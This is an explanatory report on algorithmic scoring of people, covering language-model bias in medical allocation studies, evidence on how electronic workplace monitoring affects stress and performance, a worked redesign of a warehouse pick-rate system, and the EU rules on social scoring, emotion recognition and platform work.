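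A neutral answer does not help a hospital with one ventilator and two patients, but a lottery, which Childress proposed for dialysis, would. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models usually picked a patient even when they could have flipped a coin, whereas people were more often undecided. GPT-4o's perfect neutrality about nationality is therefore a poor guide to how models choose between patients who differ in medical or personal ways. Human judgment is not a reliable benchmark either, because people's answers about kidney allocation are diverse and unstable, as *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes.

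The forced choices are still useful for finding biases that a model's polite answers don't reveal, but they don't show that it would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person. Later in 2025, *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, applied a similar method to newer models and found that only xAI's Grok 4 Fast treated people roughly equally across race and sex. The unequal rates thus persisted in models after GPT-4o, but the rerun shares the original method's weaknesses.

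### When only the patient's description changes

Hospitals are more likely to ask a language model about one patient than to have it compare nationalities. Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested single-patient use in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. In the version that Nature Medicine published in April 2025, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each written 32 ways with the same clinical facts and a different social description. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs.

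The models recommended advanced imaging, such as CT and MRI scans, significantly more often for patients described as having a high income than for those with low or middle incomes. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. These patterns appeared in all nine models, and clinical guidelines did not justify them, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

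With 1.7 million outputs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of a gap matters more than its significance. Extra scans can involve radiation and lead to unnecessary treatment, so they don't always benefit patients. But a model that recommends a scan for a rich patient's headache and not for a poor patient's identical one is responding to wealth. It has probably learned this from medical texts and records in which richer patients get more tests, much as the Austrian model learned from employers' past decisions about mothers. The poorer patient can get less care even if the model hasn't ranked the two by worth.

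Income bias appears in Chinese models as well as American ones. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan and found that income and health insurance were among the main sources of bias, along with sex and ethnicity. The direction of the bias varied with the task. For instance, Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients more often.

### Tests on newer models

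Studies from 2026, using different designs, still find that social details change models' medical recommendations. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 between March and May. They told each model to concentrate on clinical factors and to divide its recommendation between two patients, both of whom would gain about 20 QALYs if the treatment worked. Patient A had an 85% chance of success and patient B had 82.5%, so their expected gains were 17 and 16.5 QALYs respectively. After the model answered, the researchers asked again with one added contrast between the patients, for example that B had a lower-income background.

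The models tended to move towards B if B was a caregiver, was a parent or had a lower income, and away from B if B was older. Sex made no meaningful difference. Repeating the case unchanged had no significant effect, and neither did adding whether the case number was odd or even, so the models were responding to the social information and not just to being asked twice. A clear medical difference mostly prevented these shifts, which shrank when B's chance fell to 78.75% and were not meaningful when the gap was 5 QALYs.

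Seattle's committee also gave weight to dependants, so the preference for caregivers and parents is a mild form of ranking by social worth. The preference for poorer patients contrasts with the committee's interest in income and with the extra scans for richer patients in the 2025 study. These results may be compatible because a model may copy how doctors usually treat rich patients when it sees only one, but take the contrast as a cue to favour the disadvantaged patient when it sees a rich and a poor patient side by side.

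Gibson and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Some models shifted further when B was described as "disadvantaged" and A as "privileged". When the extra information came in a fresh conversation, where the model could not see its first answer, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2.5 typically shifted much less, while DeepSeek often shifted more. The researchers suspect that a model takes a follow-up question containing a new fact as a hint that the fact should matter. A junior doctor might think the same if a consultant mentioned that a patient was a single mother and then asked her to reconsider.

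Models' stated principles can differ from these choices. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on conflicts between four principles of medical ethics, and every model chose justice most often. They usually treated justice as equal shares, and less often as help according to need. Equal shares avoid judging anyone's worth, but they can leave a severely ill patient with too little treatment to help.

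*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that in emergency triage, language models handled missing data and unfamiliar cases better than older machine learning methods, but also showed biases across combinations of sex and race. If a hospital adopted a language model for its accuracy and tried to remove the bias by deleting every social detail from its input, it would also delete facts that affect treatment. A homeless patient with diabetes, for example, may have nowhere to keep insulin cold.

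## What monitoring does to workers, and how design changes it

Many employers measure their staff through every shift, whereas a hospital short of beds may score a patient only once. This constant monitoring can wear workers down even if no decision ever goes against them. Psychologists have studied these effects since the 1980s, and have also tested employers' main reason for monitoring, which is that people work better when they are measured.

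### What the pooled studies find

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, pooled 63 studies covering 70 separate groups of people and converted every result into a correlation. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things are unrelated. The last column of the table gives the range in which the true average probably lies. Counterproductive behaviour includes slacking, wasting materials and mistreating colleagues.

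| Outcome | Groups studied | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

The effects on people are small. Suppose an employer monitors half of a large workforce. If the correlation between monitoring and stress is 0.11, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference.

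Performance did not change on average, but the effect varied a lot between studies. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.10, so most would lie between −0.21 and 0.19. Some systems probably improve people's work and others make it worse.

Other reviews reach similar conclusions. König (2024), in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, describes the overall effect on performance as neutral. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had better attitudes when employers monitored more openly and less invasively. Their 2023 version, which covered 94 samples, found that monitoring did not improve performance, and that it increased stress whatever form it took.

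Carroll (2006) had reached a more favourable result by looking only at systems that give workers feedback, where more monitoring went with better performance. Siegel and colleagues also found a slightly better correlation with performance for such systems, at 0.05, though it could easily be zero. But monitoring's correlation with stress was 0.27 with feedback and −0.02 without it, and its correlation with job satisfaction was −0.31 with feedback and −0.10 without it. If feedback does improve output, the improvement seems to come with more stress and lower job satisfaction.

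The largest recent European evidence comes from a 2024 survey of working conditions. According to Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), 19% of employees in the EU said a computer program monitored their performance, 18% that one allocated their tasks and 10% that one set their working hours. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, then looked at *job strain*, which occurs when a job's demands exceed the worker's resources, such as autonomy and support.

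Performance monitoring had the most consistent links with poor health and well-being. Monitored employees in strained jobs reported more exhaustion, more work-family conflict, and less engagement with their work. The combined effect of strain and monitoring was slightly worse than the sum of their separate effects. Automated task allocation did not change the effects of strain, and automated scheduling may have eased them slightly.

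### Which studies can show cause

Surveys like Eurofound's cannot show that monitoring caused the exhaustion. Employers may monitor most closely in jobs where volume matters most, such as call-centre work, and those jobs might be exhausting without any software. Exhausted people may also be more likely to notice monitoring. The same problem affects a survey of 27,250 workers by the EU's workplace safety agency, cited by Bowdler (2025), in which each step up in the intensity of algorithmic management was associated with a 21% rise in psychosocial risks.

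A randomised experiment avoids this problem because chance decides who works under monitoring, but most experiments in this field are short laboratory studies. In one, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation between monitoring and stress of 0.00 in laboratories and 0.16 in real workplaces. They think that laboratory studies underestimate the harm, which is plausible, since burnout takes much longer to develop. But only three of the workplace studies were experiments, so the higher figure may partly reflect monitored jobs being worse in other ways. The evidence that monitoring causes some stress is reasonably good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

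The most informative studies randomise within a real workplace, or compare workplaces that adopt the same system at different times. Some of these find gains. In an experiment published in 2020, the economists Greer Gosnell, John List and Robert Metcalfe worked with 335 captains at Virgin Atlantic for eight months. The airline recorded how efficiently captains used fuel, and the researchers randomly chose which of them also got feedback, personal targets or a donation to charity for meeting the targets. Targets worked well, and the captains who could earn donations reported higher job satisfaction. Fuel efficiency also improved among captains who got none of these and only knew that the airline was recording it. Every captain in the study knew this, so that result rests on a comparison with earlier flights.

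The airline had told the captains that it was not setting up a league table. The captains also had wide discretion and secure, well-paid jobs. A picker who has to scan whatever the screen displays has much less room to find a better way of working.

A study by Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee compared 392 American restaurants that adopted theft-monitoring software at different times. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because existing staff changed their behaviour. Since waiters earn tips, honest staff gained as well.

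There is also good evidence that software can protect workers from favouritism, or at least from the suspicion of it. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* describes a 15-day experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Half of the pickers received their lists of items from a machine and half from a person. Both followed the same rule, so the lists were equally fair. The pickers with the machine rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation and worked 16% to 18% more efficiently. The experiment involved only 50 workers, who were paid by the hour, according to UCLA Anderson Review. It also tested only how tasks were assigned, so it is weak evidence of whether workers would welcome the same machine timing them.

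### Choosing what to measure

An employer that wants to know why orders are late can measure the process rather than individual workers. INCODING, a European research project on algorithmic management, studied a German industrial company whose software only changed the sequence of orders. Productivity and punctuality improved, and work intensity did not change.

A team figure also usefully hides some of what individuals do. If one of ten pickers in a zone stops, the zone's rate falls by 10%, and a supervisor will notice. If one slows by a fifth, the rate falls by 2%, which is hard to tell from chance. The firm will therefore find most blockages and miss some slow workers. Even the firm may be better off this way. When a Californian garment factory moved its sewers from individual piece rates to team pay in the 1990s, productivity rose by about 14%, according to a study by Barton Hamilton,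 Jack Nickerson and Hideo Owan. The workers could choose whether to join a team, and pay changed along with the measure, so the result is only indirect evidence for team monitoring.

An employer that measures individuals should show how uncertain each figure is. A picker whose weekly rate normally varies by six items an hour either way could appear on the dashboard as "80 to 92" instead of "86". There is little direct evidence on whether managers who see a range treat people better. The reason to show one is that scores can differ by chance, as those of Houston's teachers often did.

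Allowances for illness, disability and care correct a different error. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, a literature review for Eurofound by Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk (2025), describes scheduling software that relied on standard timings for each task. If an employer takes those timings from young, fit workers, older and disabled workers will look slow whenever they do the job properly. Allowances reduce a worker's privacy, because someone has to know about the condition. But the reason can stay with the occupational health service, since the scoring software needs only a list of hours to skip or a different standard for that person.

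### Choosing what to do with the figures

Replacing a ranking with a fixed standard removes the flags that forced ranking produces by chance, and it may also improve output. In a three-year experiment with 1,754 furniture salespeople, whose pay depended only on their own sales, the economist Iwan Barankay stopped telling some of them their rank, and their sales rose by 11%. Many had put less effort into the brands concerned after learning that they ranked lower than they expected.

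Fixed standards can do harm too. Siegel and colleagues found that the correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.25 where workers had performance targets and −0.08 where they had none. The difficulty of the target presumably matters, but the pooled studies don't allow a comparison of easy and hard ones.

The evidence on coaching comes mostly from call centres. Riso and colleagues cite a survey of 347 advisers in two British centres, in which those who thought the monitoring was meant to develop their skills were less exhausted and depressed. In another survey, of 1,894 unionised call-centre workers, burnout was lower where unions had pressed employers to use performance data fairly and for training. These are correlations, and employers who use monitoring well probably do other things well too. Siegel and colleagues found too few studies to test whether a developmental purpose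 reduced stress. Their finding on feedback suggests that constant messages from software can be stressful even if the employer calls them coaching.

Who can see the data matters as well. *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025), from the German university FAU, summarises an experiment in which 886 people read descriptions of monitoring systems. When managers had access to the data, participants expected more intrusion and more anxiety about evaluation, and accepted the system less. They only imagined being monitored, but the result supports a design in which workers and their coaches see the details and managers see only totals.

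Nobody seems to have measured whether short retention reduces stress. The argument for short retention is that employers who keep old data may be tempted to find new uses for them. Riso and colleagues call this *function creep*, as when an employer collects data for personnel administration and later uses them for performance management or surveillance. A ban on reuse addresses this directly, but workers cannot easily tell whether an employer obeys it, whereas deletion is easier to check.

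### Involving workers before the launch

Workers know things about a job that its data leave out, and these are easiest to raise before the employer has bought the software. The evidence suggests that giving workers influence over technology reduces some harms more than others. Riso and colleagues report a survey of 6,769 union members in the Nordic countries that estimated how algorithmic management related to working conditions. Where workers had little influence over technology, the relation between algorithmic management and autonomy was −0.25, and the relation with trust was −0.21. Where they had a lot, the figures were 0.06 and 0.04, so the negative relation had practically disappeared.

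Giving workers influence over the systems reduced the pressure but did not remove it. The relation between monitoring and stress fell from 0.22 to 0.12 and the relation with workload from 0.14 to 0.07, but the relation with job insecurity stayed about the same, at 0.15 and 0.19. Openness about the systems helped less, lowering the figure for stress only from 0.22 to 0.18. An employer that explains its software but gives workers no say in it should therefore not expect much relief.

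*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports an OECD laboratory experiment on consultation in three German manufacturing firms. Workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, which the researchers altered in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council members then consulted one another about the design and agreed on versions they thought would keep the productivity gains and also improve the work. According to Riso and colleagues, the consultations reduced conflict and produced agreement on features that helped learning and communication. Features affecting autonomy were the hardest to settle.

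Aloisi and De Stefano cite the experiment as evidence that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. This slightly overstates the result, which concerns what participants expected of a simulated system. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more people and in other sectors and countries. Germany is also a favourable setting for consultation, because works councils there have a legal right to a say in monitoring technology, so managers are used to negotiating. Managers elsewhere could consult workers and still install the original system unchanged.

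Evidence from real workplaces is similar but harder to interpret. The EU's workplace safety agency compared two car manufacturers, one in Belgium and one in Italy, whose software did similar jobs. The Belgian company imposed its system from above and used it mainly to enforce productivity, and its workers had little autonomy and more stress. The Italian company involved workers in shaping the tools, and autonomy, skills and safety improved. But the Belgian plant also had many temporary workers and high turnover, while the Italian one had a stable workforce, which could explain part of the difference.

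### A pick-rate system before and after

Suppose a warehouse has 100 pickers who average 100 items an hour. Their long-run rates have a standard deviation of 8 items. Each picker's rate also varies from week to week, with a standard deviation of 6, because of the mix of goods, the distances between shelves and luck. Both kinds of variation are normally distributed.

Each week, the old system divides each picker's items by their hours, ranks all 100 pickers and sends the lowest ten a warning. In a typical week, those are the pickers below about 87 items an hour.

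Management and staff then agree on a new system with a fixed standard of 90 items an hour. It uses four-week averages, which halves the standard deviation due to chance from 6 to 3, and flags a picker only if the average is below 84, two standard deviations under the standard. It leaves out hours spent training colleagues and the first two weeks after sick leave, and it allows personal standards for people with disabilities. A flag leads to a conversation and an offer of coaching. The firm deletes individual scans after seven days, keeps only weekly totals for twelve weeks and uses them for nothing else. Supervisors see live figures for each zone of ten pickers, but not for each person.

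The table shows what happens to six pickers.

| Picker | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Usually manages 100, but has one week at 86 | Warned | Average of 100, 102, 98 and 86 is 96.5, no flag |
| At 84 for two weeks after sick leave | Warned twice | Those weeks do not count, no flag |
| Picks 100 an hour but spends 5 of 35 hours training others | Recorded as 86, warned in most weeks | Recorded as 100, no flag |
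| Long-run rate of 80, with an arm impairment and a personal standard of 75 | Warned in 88% of weeks | Above the personal standard, no flag |
| Long-run rate of 88 | Warned in about 45% of weeks | Flagged in 9% of four-week periods |
| Long-run rate of 80 for no known reason | Warned in 88% of weeks | Flagged in 91% of four-week periods |

The old system sends 40 warnings in four weeks. Even without illness or training, about four in ten of those warnings go to people whose long-run rate is at least 90. The new system produces about three flags in the same period, nearly all for people whose long-run rate is below the standard.

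The drawback is that the firm misses some slow workers. Under these assumptions, about 11 of the 100 pickers have a long-run rate below the standard of 90 items an hour, and the new system identifies only three of them in any four weeks. The other eight fall short by a combined 19 or so items an hour. The warehouse picks 10,000 items an hour, so even if coaching could bring all eight up to the standard, the firm would gain only about 0.2%.

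The firm may lose more by giving up the pressure a ranking puts on everyone. If fear of being in the bottom ten made all the pickers 2% faster, the firm would lose 200 items an hour by ending it, ten times the loss from missing the slow workers. The pooled studies found no such gain on average, and the salespeople in Barankay's study sold more when they weren't shown their ranks, but neither result rules out a gain in this warehouse. A company with 20 warehouses could find out by randomly choosing ten to change first, then comparing output, mistakes, injuries and resignations between the two groups.

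There are also smaller drawbacks. Pickers have a reason to exaggerate the time they spend on training, so a supervisor must confirm it. A lazy worker can go unnoticed for longer, and the firm will have only twelve weekly totals as evidence if a worker disputes a dismissal.

The redesign also does not make 90 items an hour any safer. Given the evidence on injuries at Amazon, the firm should first find out how many lifts and reaches a worker's body can withstand in a shift, and set the standard below that.

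### Does the objective matter more than the technology?

*Algorithmic management isn't the problem* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the redesign above addresses the right problem. It considers the technology "inherently neutral" and blames the harm on what employers tell it to optimise, usually speed and cost. It points out that the same mathematics can include workers' interests, such as minimum rest, preferred tasks or stable hours.

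Suppose software must share out a day's orders among three pickers. The fastest plan takes 1,000 minutes and gives one picker 300 heavy lifts. Another plan takes 1,020 minutes and gives each of them 100. A program that minimises time chooses the first. If it instead minimises

minutes + *w* × (heavy lifts by the most burdened picker)

it switches to the second as soon as *w* is above 0.1, because the extra 20 minutes then cost less than the 200 lifts saved. The program is otherwise the same. Somebody has to choose *w*, which is why CEPS wants workers to take part in the design and be able to see such trade-offs.

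One way to test the view is to compare different uses of similar technology. Eurofound found that monitoring harms strained workers more than task allocation does, which fits the view well. So does Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026), a survey with almost 4,000 responses from online platform workers. About 43% worked under intensive surveillance, rankings, restricted choice of tasks and penalties, while 14% had little of any of these. Platforms can evidently organise the same kind of remote work with either heavy or light control.

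*Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?*, an experiment with food delivery riders in Asia, compared riders who had to take the orders an algorithm gave them with riders who chose from a list it recommended. Those who chose took longer to deliver but earned more for the distance they travelled, so which system looks better depends on whether it is judged by delivery time or by those earnings.

Workers can also react differently to the same objective depending on who or what applies it, so the technology is not neutral. In Alibaba's warehouse, the same rule seemed much fairer to workers when it came from a machine. Decisions about people's careers tend to produce the reverse reaction. Moritz and Pomrehn, in *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, pooled 73 samples with 24,578 people and found that algorithmic decisions were associated with lower perceived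 fairness and trust. The task likely explains the difference, since people may accept a machine that hands out lists of 20 items, which requires no judgment of anyone, but object to one that decides on a promotion and cannot listen to them.

The employer's objective matters a great deal, but the technology also affects what the employer could do later with the records, whatever its stated aim today. INCODING's other German case was a delivery service whose app matched riders with orders. Management strongly denied using the data to discipline anyone, but the works council said this happened informally. The council lacked the expertise to analyse the software, so it would have struggled to prove its claim.

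## European Union rules on scoring people

EU law gives workers some legal rights to learn how scoring software works, which a works council needs if it suspects an employer of misusing scores. EU law also bans a few ways of scoring people. The bans are in the AI Act of 2024, which takes effect in stages, and they have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

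### Social scoring, element by element

*Social scoring* means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits and treating them worse in unrelated or disproportionate ways. Article 5 of the AI Act forbids both public bodies and private companies to do this. The ban covers a score only if all of the following are true:

- An AI system evaluates or classifies people.
- It does so over a certain period of time.
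- It relies on their social behaviour, or on known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics.
- The score leads to worse treatment of a person or group.
- That treatment occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

The European Commission interprets these elements in *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind the courts. Under this interpretation, an employer's productivity score easily meets several of them. The Commission counts performance at work as a personal characteristic, and a score that covers three weeks of insurance claims is not a one-time rating. The score can also lead to worse treatment when a manager makes the final decision, if the AI's output plays a sufficiently important role. The EU Court of Justice reasoned similarly about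 SCHUFA's credit scores.

Most cases therefore depend on whether the software counts as AI and what the employer does with the result. Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction or a recommendation, which excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The insurance clerk's original score, 0.7 times speed plus 0.3 times accuracy, is such a rule, so the ban cannot apply to it.

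Recital 31, part of the introduction to the EU's AI Act, gives one reason for the ban on social scoring: the practice may violate the right to dignity and non-discrimination. But it also says the ban should not affect lawful evaluations done for a specific purpose, which describes most appraisals at work.

### The same score at work and at the bank

Suppose the insurer replaces its formula with a machine-learning model that grades the clerk's files, and pays a €600 quarterly bonus for scores of at least 85. Because of her pneumonia, she scores 81.9 and gets nothing. The insurer has not broken the ban, because the data came from her job, the consequence concerns pay for that job, and losing a bonus is a proportionate response to output below the standard. She could argue that the result is unjustified because the model ignored her illness, but sick-leave rules or a collective agreement would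 probably help her more.

A consequence inside the firm could still be disproportionate. If the insurer excluded her from its health plan for a year because of three slow weeks, she would have a much better case under the last element.

If the insurer passed the 81.9 to a bank, and the bank added half a percentage point to the interest on the clerk's €200,000 mortgage, she would pay about €1,000 more in the first year. The bank might argue that the contexts are related, since people who perform badly are more likely to lose their jobs and miss payments. Banks could use the same argument to justify considering people's health, marriages and friendships, all of which may also help predict repayment. The Commission's examples of prohibited practices include a credit agency that uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide on housing loans. The bank can already see the clerk's income on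 her payslip and her job security in her contract, so it hardly needs a count of insurance claims. A landlord would have even less justification for rejecting her over the score.

If the insurer's old formula produced the 81.9, the higher interest hurts her just as much, but the ban applies only if the bank feeds the number into its own AI system. Otherwise she would have to rely on the GDPR, which forbids companies to reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one the data was collected for.

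One of the Commission's examples resembles how Austria's employment service, AMS, sorted job seekers. In it, a public employment agency scores unemployed people to decide who gets support, using marital status and chronic illness as well as age and education. The Commission objects to using information with no apparent link to the purpose of the score. AMS could reply that health and care duties did have a statistical link to finding work. Its system might also not be covered by the rules, because the Commission's separate guidelines on the definition of AI mention logistic regression, the method AMS used, among established techniques that can fall outside that definition.

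### Inferring emotions at work

The Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission limits this ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. An employer may therefore analyse the wording of a message for anger, but not the sender's tone of voice.

The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use that exception to prevent theft, and general monitoring of stress or burnout does not qualify as medical use. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so a haulage company may use a camera that warns a driver who is falling asleep. Software may detect that someone is smiling, as long as it does not infer that the person is happy.

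The table applies these rules to four kinds of call-centre software.

| Software | Banned? | High-risk duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Formula based on calls per hour | No | No, because it is not AI |
| Language model that grades an adviser's empathy from a transcript | No | Yes |
| AI that infers customers' anger from their voices, to help advisers respond | No | Yes |
| AI that infers advisers' anger from their voices | Yes | Not applicable |

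The rule in the second row leaves a gap because it lets an employer grade empathy from a transcript, though not from the voice itself. The distinction makes sense as a protection against intrusion, since people control their words better than their voices, but it does little for an adviser who loses part of a bonus because of an inaccurate grade.

### High-risk systems and the delay

The Act's *high-risk* category includes AI that employers use to hire, promote, dismiss, monitor or evaluate workers, or to assign them tasks according to their behaviour or traits. These systems are legal, but suppliers must manage their risks, check the quality of their data, document how they work and design them so that a person can oversee them. Suppliers assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

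Employers have lighter duties. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, mentions only the duties to inform workers before using a high-risk system and to ensure human oversight. The Act also requires employers to follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months unless data protection law requires otherwise. That exception matters because Amazon lost a case in France over keeping 31 days of scanner data. People affected by a serious decision can ask what role the AI played in it.

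None of these duties limits the score. A supplier must state how accurate its system is, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy for a score that leads to someone losing their job.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU's institutions agreed in May 2026, postponed them for employment systems until 2 December 2027 but did not postpone the bans. Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, which gives suppliers a reason to launch early.

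The same package weakened the rules for machines that share a workplace with people. Ståhl and Romani (2026) write in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the package removed machinery and its AI safety components from the rules that apply directly to high-risk systems. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into a separate regulation on machinery. Ståhl and Romani give the example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person. Workers may depend on such a brake in a warehouse with a demanding pick rate, where both they and the drivers are hurrying.

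### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for people who find work through apps. It covers any electronic system that monitors them or that makes or supports decisions significantly affecting them. The system does not have to be AI, so a simple average of star ratings counts.

The directive forbids platforms to process several kinds of data with such systems:

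- data on workers' emotional or psychological state;
- private conversations, including those with colleagues and workers' representatives;
- any data collected while the person is not working or offering to work;
- data used to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union;
- data used to infer sensitive facts such as ethnic origin, migration status, disability, health or sexual orientation;
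- biometric data used to identify someone by searching a database.

These limits apply from the start of recruitment, and workers cannot waive them by consenting. The emotional-state rule also covers text, so a delivery platform could not analyse a courier's chat messages for frustration, although the AI Act would allow an ordinary employer to do so.

Under the Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and any other decision that is equally harmful. Uber could argue that a brief suspension was too minor to count under Article 22 of the GDPR, but platforms cannot argue this under the directive, because it names suspensions. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Workers can also ask for an explanation of any decision that software made or supported, including how jobs are assigned.

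A worker who disagrees with a decision can request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a reasoned reply. If the platform finds that the decision violated the worker's rights, it must correct the decision within two further weeks, or pay compensation if that is no longer possible. A driver who usually earns €700 a week could lose €1,400 while waiting for the first reply. Reviewers must have the authority to overrule the software, and platforms may not punish them for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how automated decisions affect working conditions.

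Workers can also take their ratings with them to another platform, so a driver with years of good reviews need not start over. Platforms may not use automated systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers or endangers their health. The rule on pressure and health protects only those with an employment relationship, which the directive makes easier to prove by presuming one when a platform directs and controls the work.

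EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. On that day the Commission urged them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The article does not report how many countries met the deadline. Some had evidently not finished by 30 November, when Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) called on member states to adopt national laws urgently.

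If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, a driver there cannot sue a platform for breaking it, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. The driver can still rely on the GDPR, ask the courts to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, or in some cases claim damages from the state.

### What the Parliament asked for

On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the Commission to propose similar rules for all workers. An annex sets out what the Parliament wants the law to contain. The resolution has no direct effect on employers, because the Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation itself. The EU treaties let it request a proposal and require the Commission to explain a refusal.

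The resolution mentions human dignity once, in recital B, which calls for the digital transition to protect dignity and to enhance productivity and competitiveness. The recital does not specify what should happen when these goals conflict. The resolution also refers to dignity indirectly by citing Article 31 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives every worker the right to working conditions that respect their health, safety and dignity. The Parliament did not use either provision to specify a score or ranking that would violate dignity.

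It was more specific about human control. Under paragraph 17, oversight should be more than a formality, and reviewers should have the competence, training and authority to correct the software. Under Recommendation 6 in the annex, a human being should always take decisions on hiring, dismissal, the renewal of a contract, disciplinary action and "any changes in remuneration". Workers could demand an explanation of these decisions, and of task allocation, schedules and performance evaluations, if software substantially influenced them. They could ask for a review if they thought a decision infringed their rights, and the employer would have to pay adequate compensation for any damage from a confirmed infringement.

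The list of decisions reserved for people does not include performance evaluation. Software alone could produce the clerk's score, and a person would have to step in only when the insurer used the score to change her pay or discipline her.

The rule that a human must take every decision on pay could also be hard to follow in a meaningful way. A call centre with 500 advisers and a monthly bonus would need 500 human decisions a month. At three minutes each, these would take 25 hours, yet three minutes is barely enough to read a list of scores. The centre might do better to have people decide the bonus formula and examine the cases that workers dispute, but this probably would not satisfy the rule.

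Recommendation 5 would ban employers from processing certain data. Much of it follows the Platform Work Directive, but some of the wording is broader. It covers workers' "emotional, psychological or neurological states", their cognitive activity and their biometric data, without the AI Act's exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Taken literally, it would forbid fingerprint time clocks and perhaps cameras that alert drowsy lorry drivers.

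It would also forbid processing health data or inferring anything about a worker's health. This would protect workers from software used to guess who is pregnant or depressed. But it could also stop an employer from leaving sick weeks out of a productivity score, since even a list of hours to exclude may reveal an illness. A good law would need exceptions for sick pay and for data that an employer uses only for the worker's benefit.

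Other recommendations concern workers as a group. Employers would have to tell staff about a system's purpose, functioning and data, and consult their representatives before introducing or updating one that affects pay, evaluation, tasks or working time. The duty to inform covers a general description, with no reference to weights, so it would not necessarily have given IBM Japan's union more information than its settlement did. The consultation duty rests on an older directive that applies only to firms with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, depending on the country.

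### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission answered the Parliament on 10 March 2026. It promised a legislative act in principle but did not commit to specific rules, and it wanted to avoid duplicating the AI Act and the GDPR. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026) quotes a parliamentary source who called the answer "real doublespeak".

The European Commission is planning a law on working conditions, the Quality Jobs Act. On 20 July 2026 it opened a second consultation with unions and employers' organisations, which ran until 28 September. Its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists five areas: algorithmic management, health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. The stated aims for algorithmic management are more transparent and "human-centred" automated decisions and protection from excessive monitoring.

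As of 7 December 2026 the Commission had not published the proposal, so there was no official text to compare with the Parliament's list. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026), a report from Slovakia's news agency, gave 15 December as the expected date and said that unions wanted the Commission to rework the proposal. After publication, the Parliament and the member states' governments would still have to agree on the law. If it were a directive, countries would then have time to write it into national law, as they had two years to do for the Platform Work Directive.

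The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents unions at EU level, wants binding rules that keep humans in control. In a statement published by the union federation industriAll Europe, it criticised the Commission's July consultation for often listing non-legislative action as an option. Unions also have competing priorities. On 1 December, 800 workers from construction, transport, hospitality and food production rallied outside the Commission's headquarters. The construction workers' federation, EFBWW, reported that their main demands were limits on subcontracting, regulation of labour intermediaries and stronger inspections.

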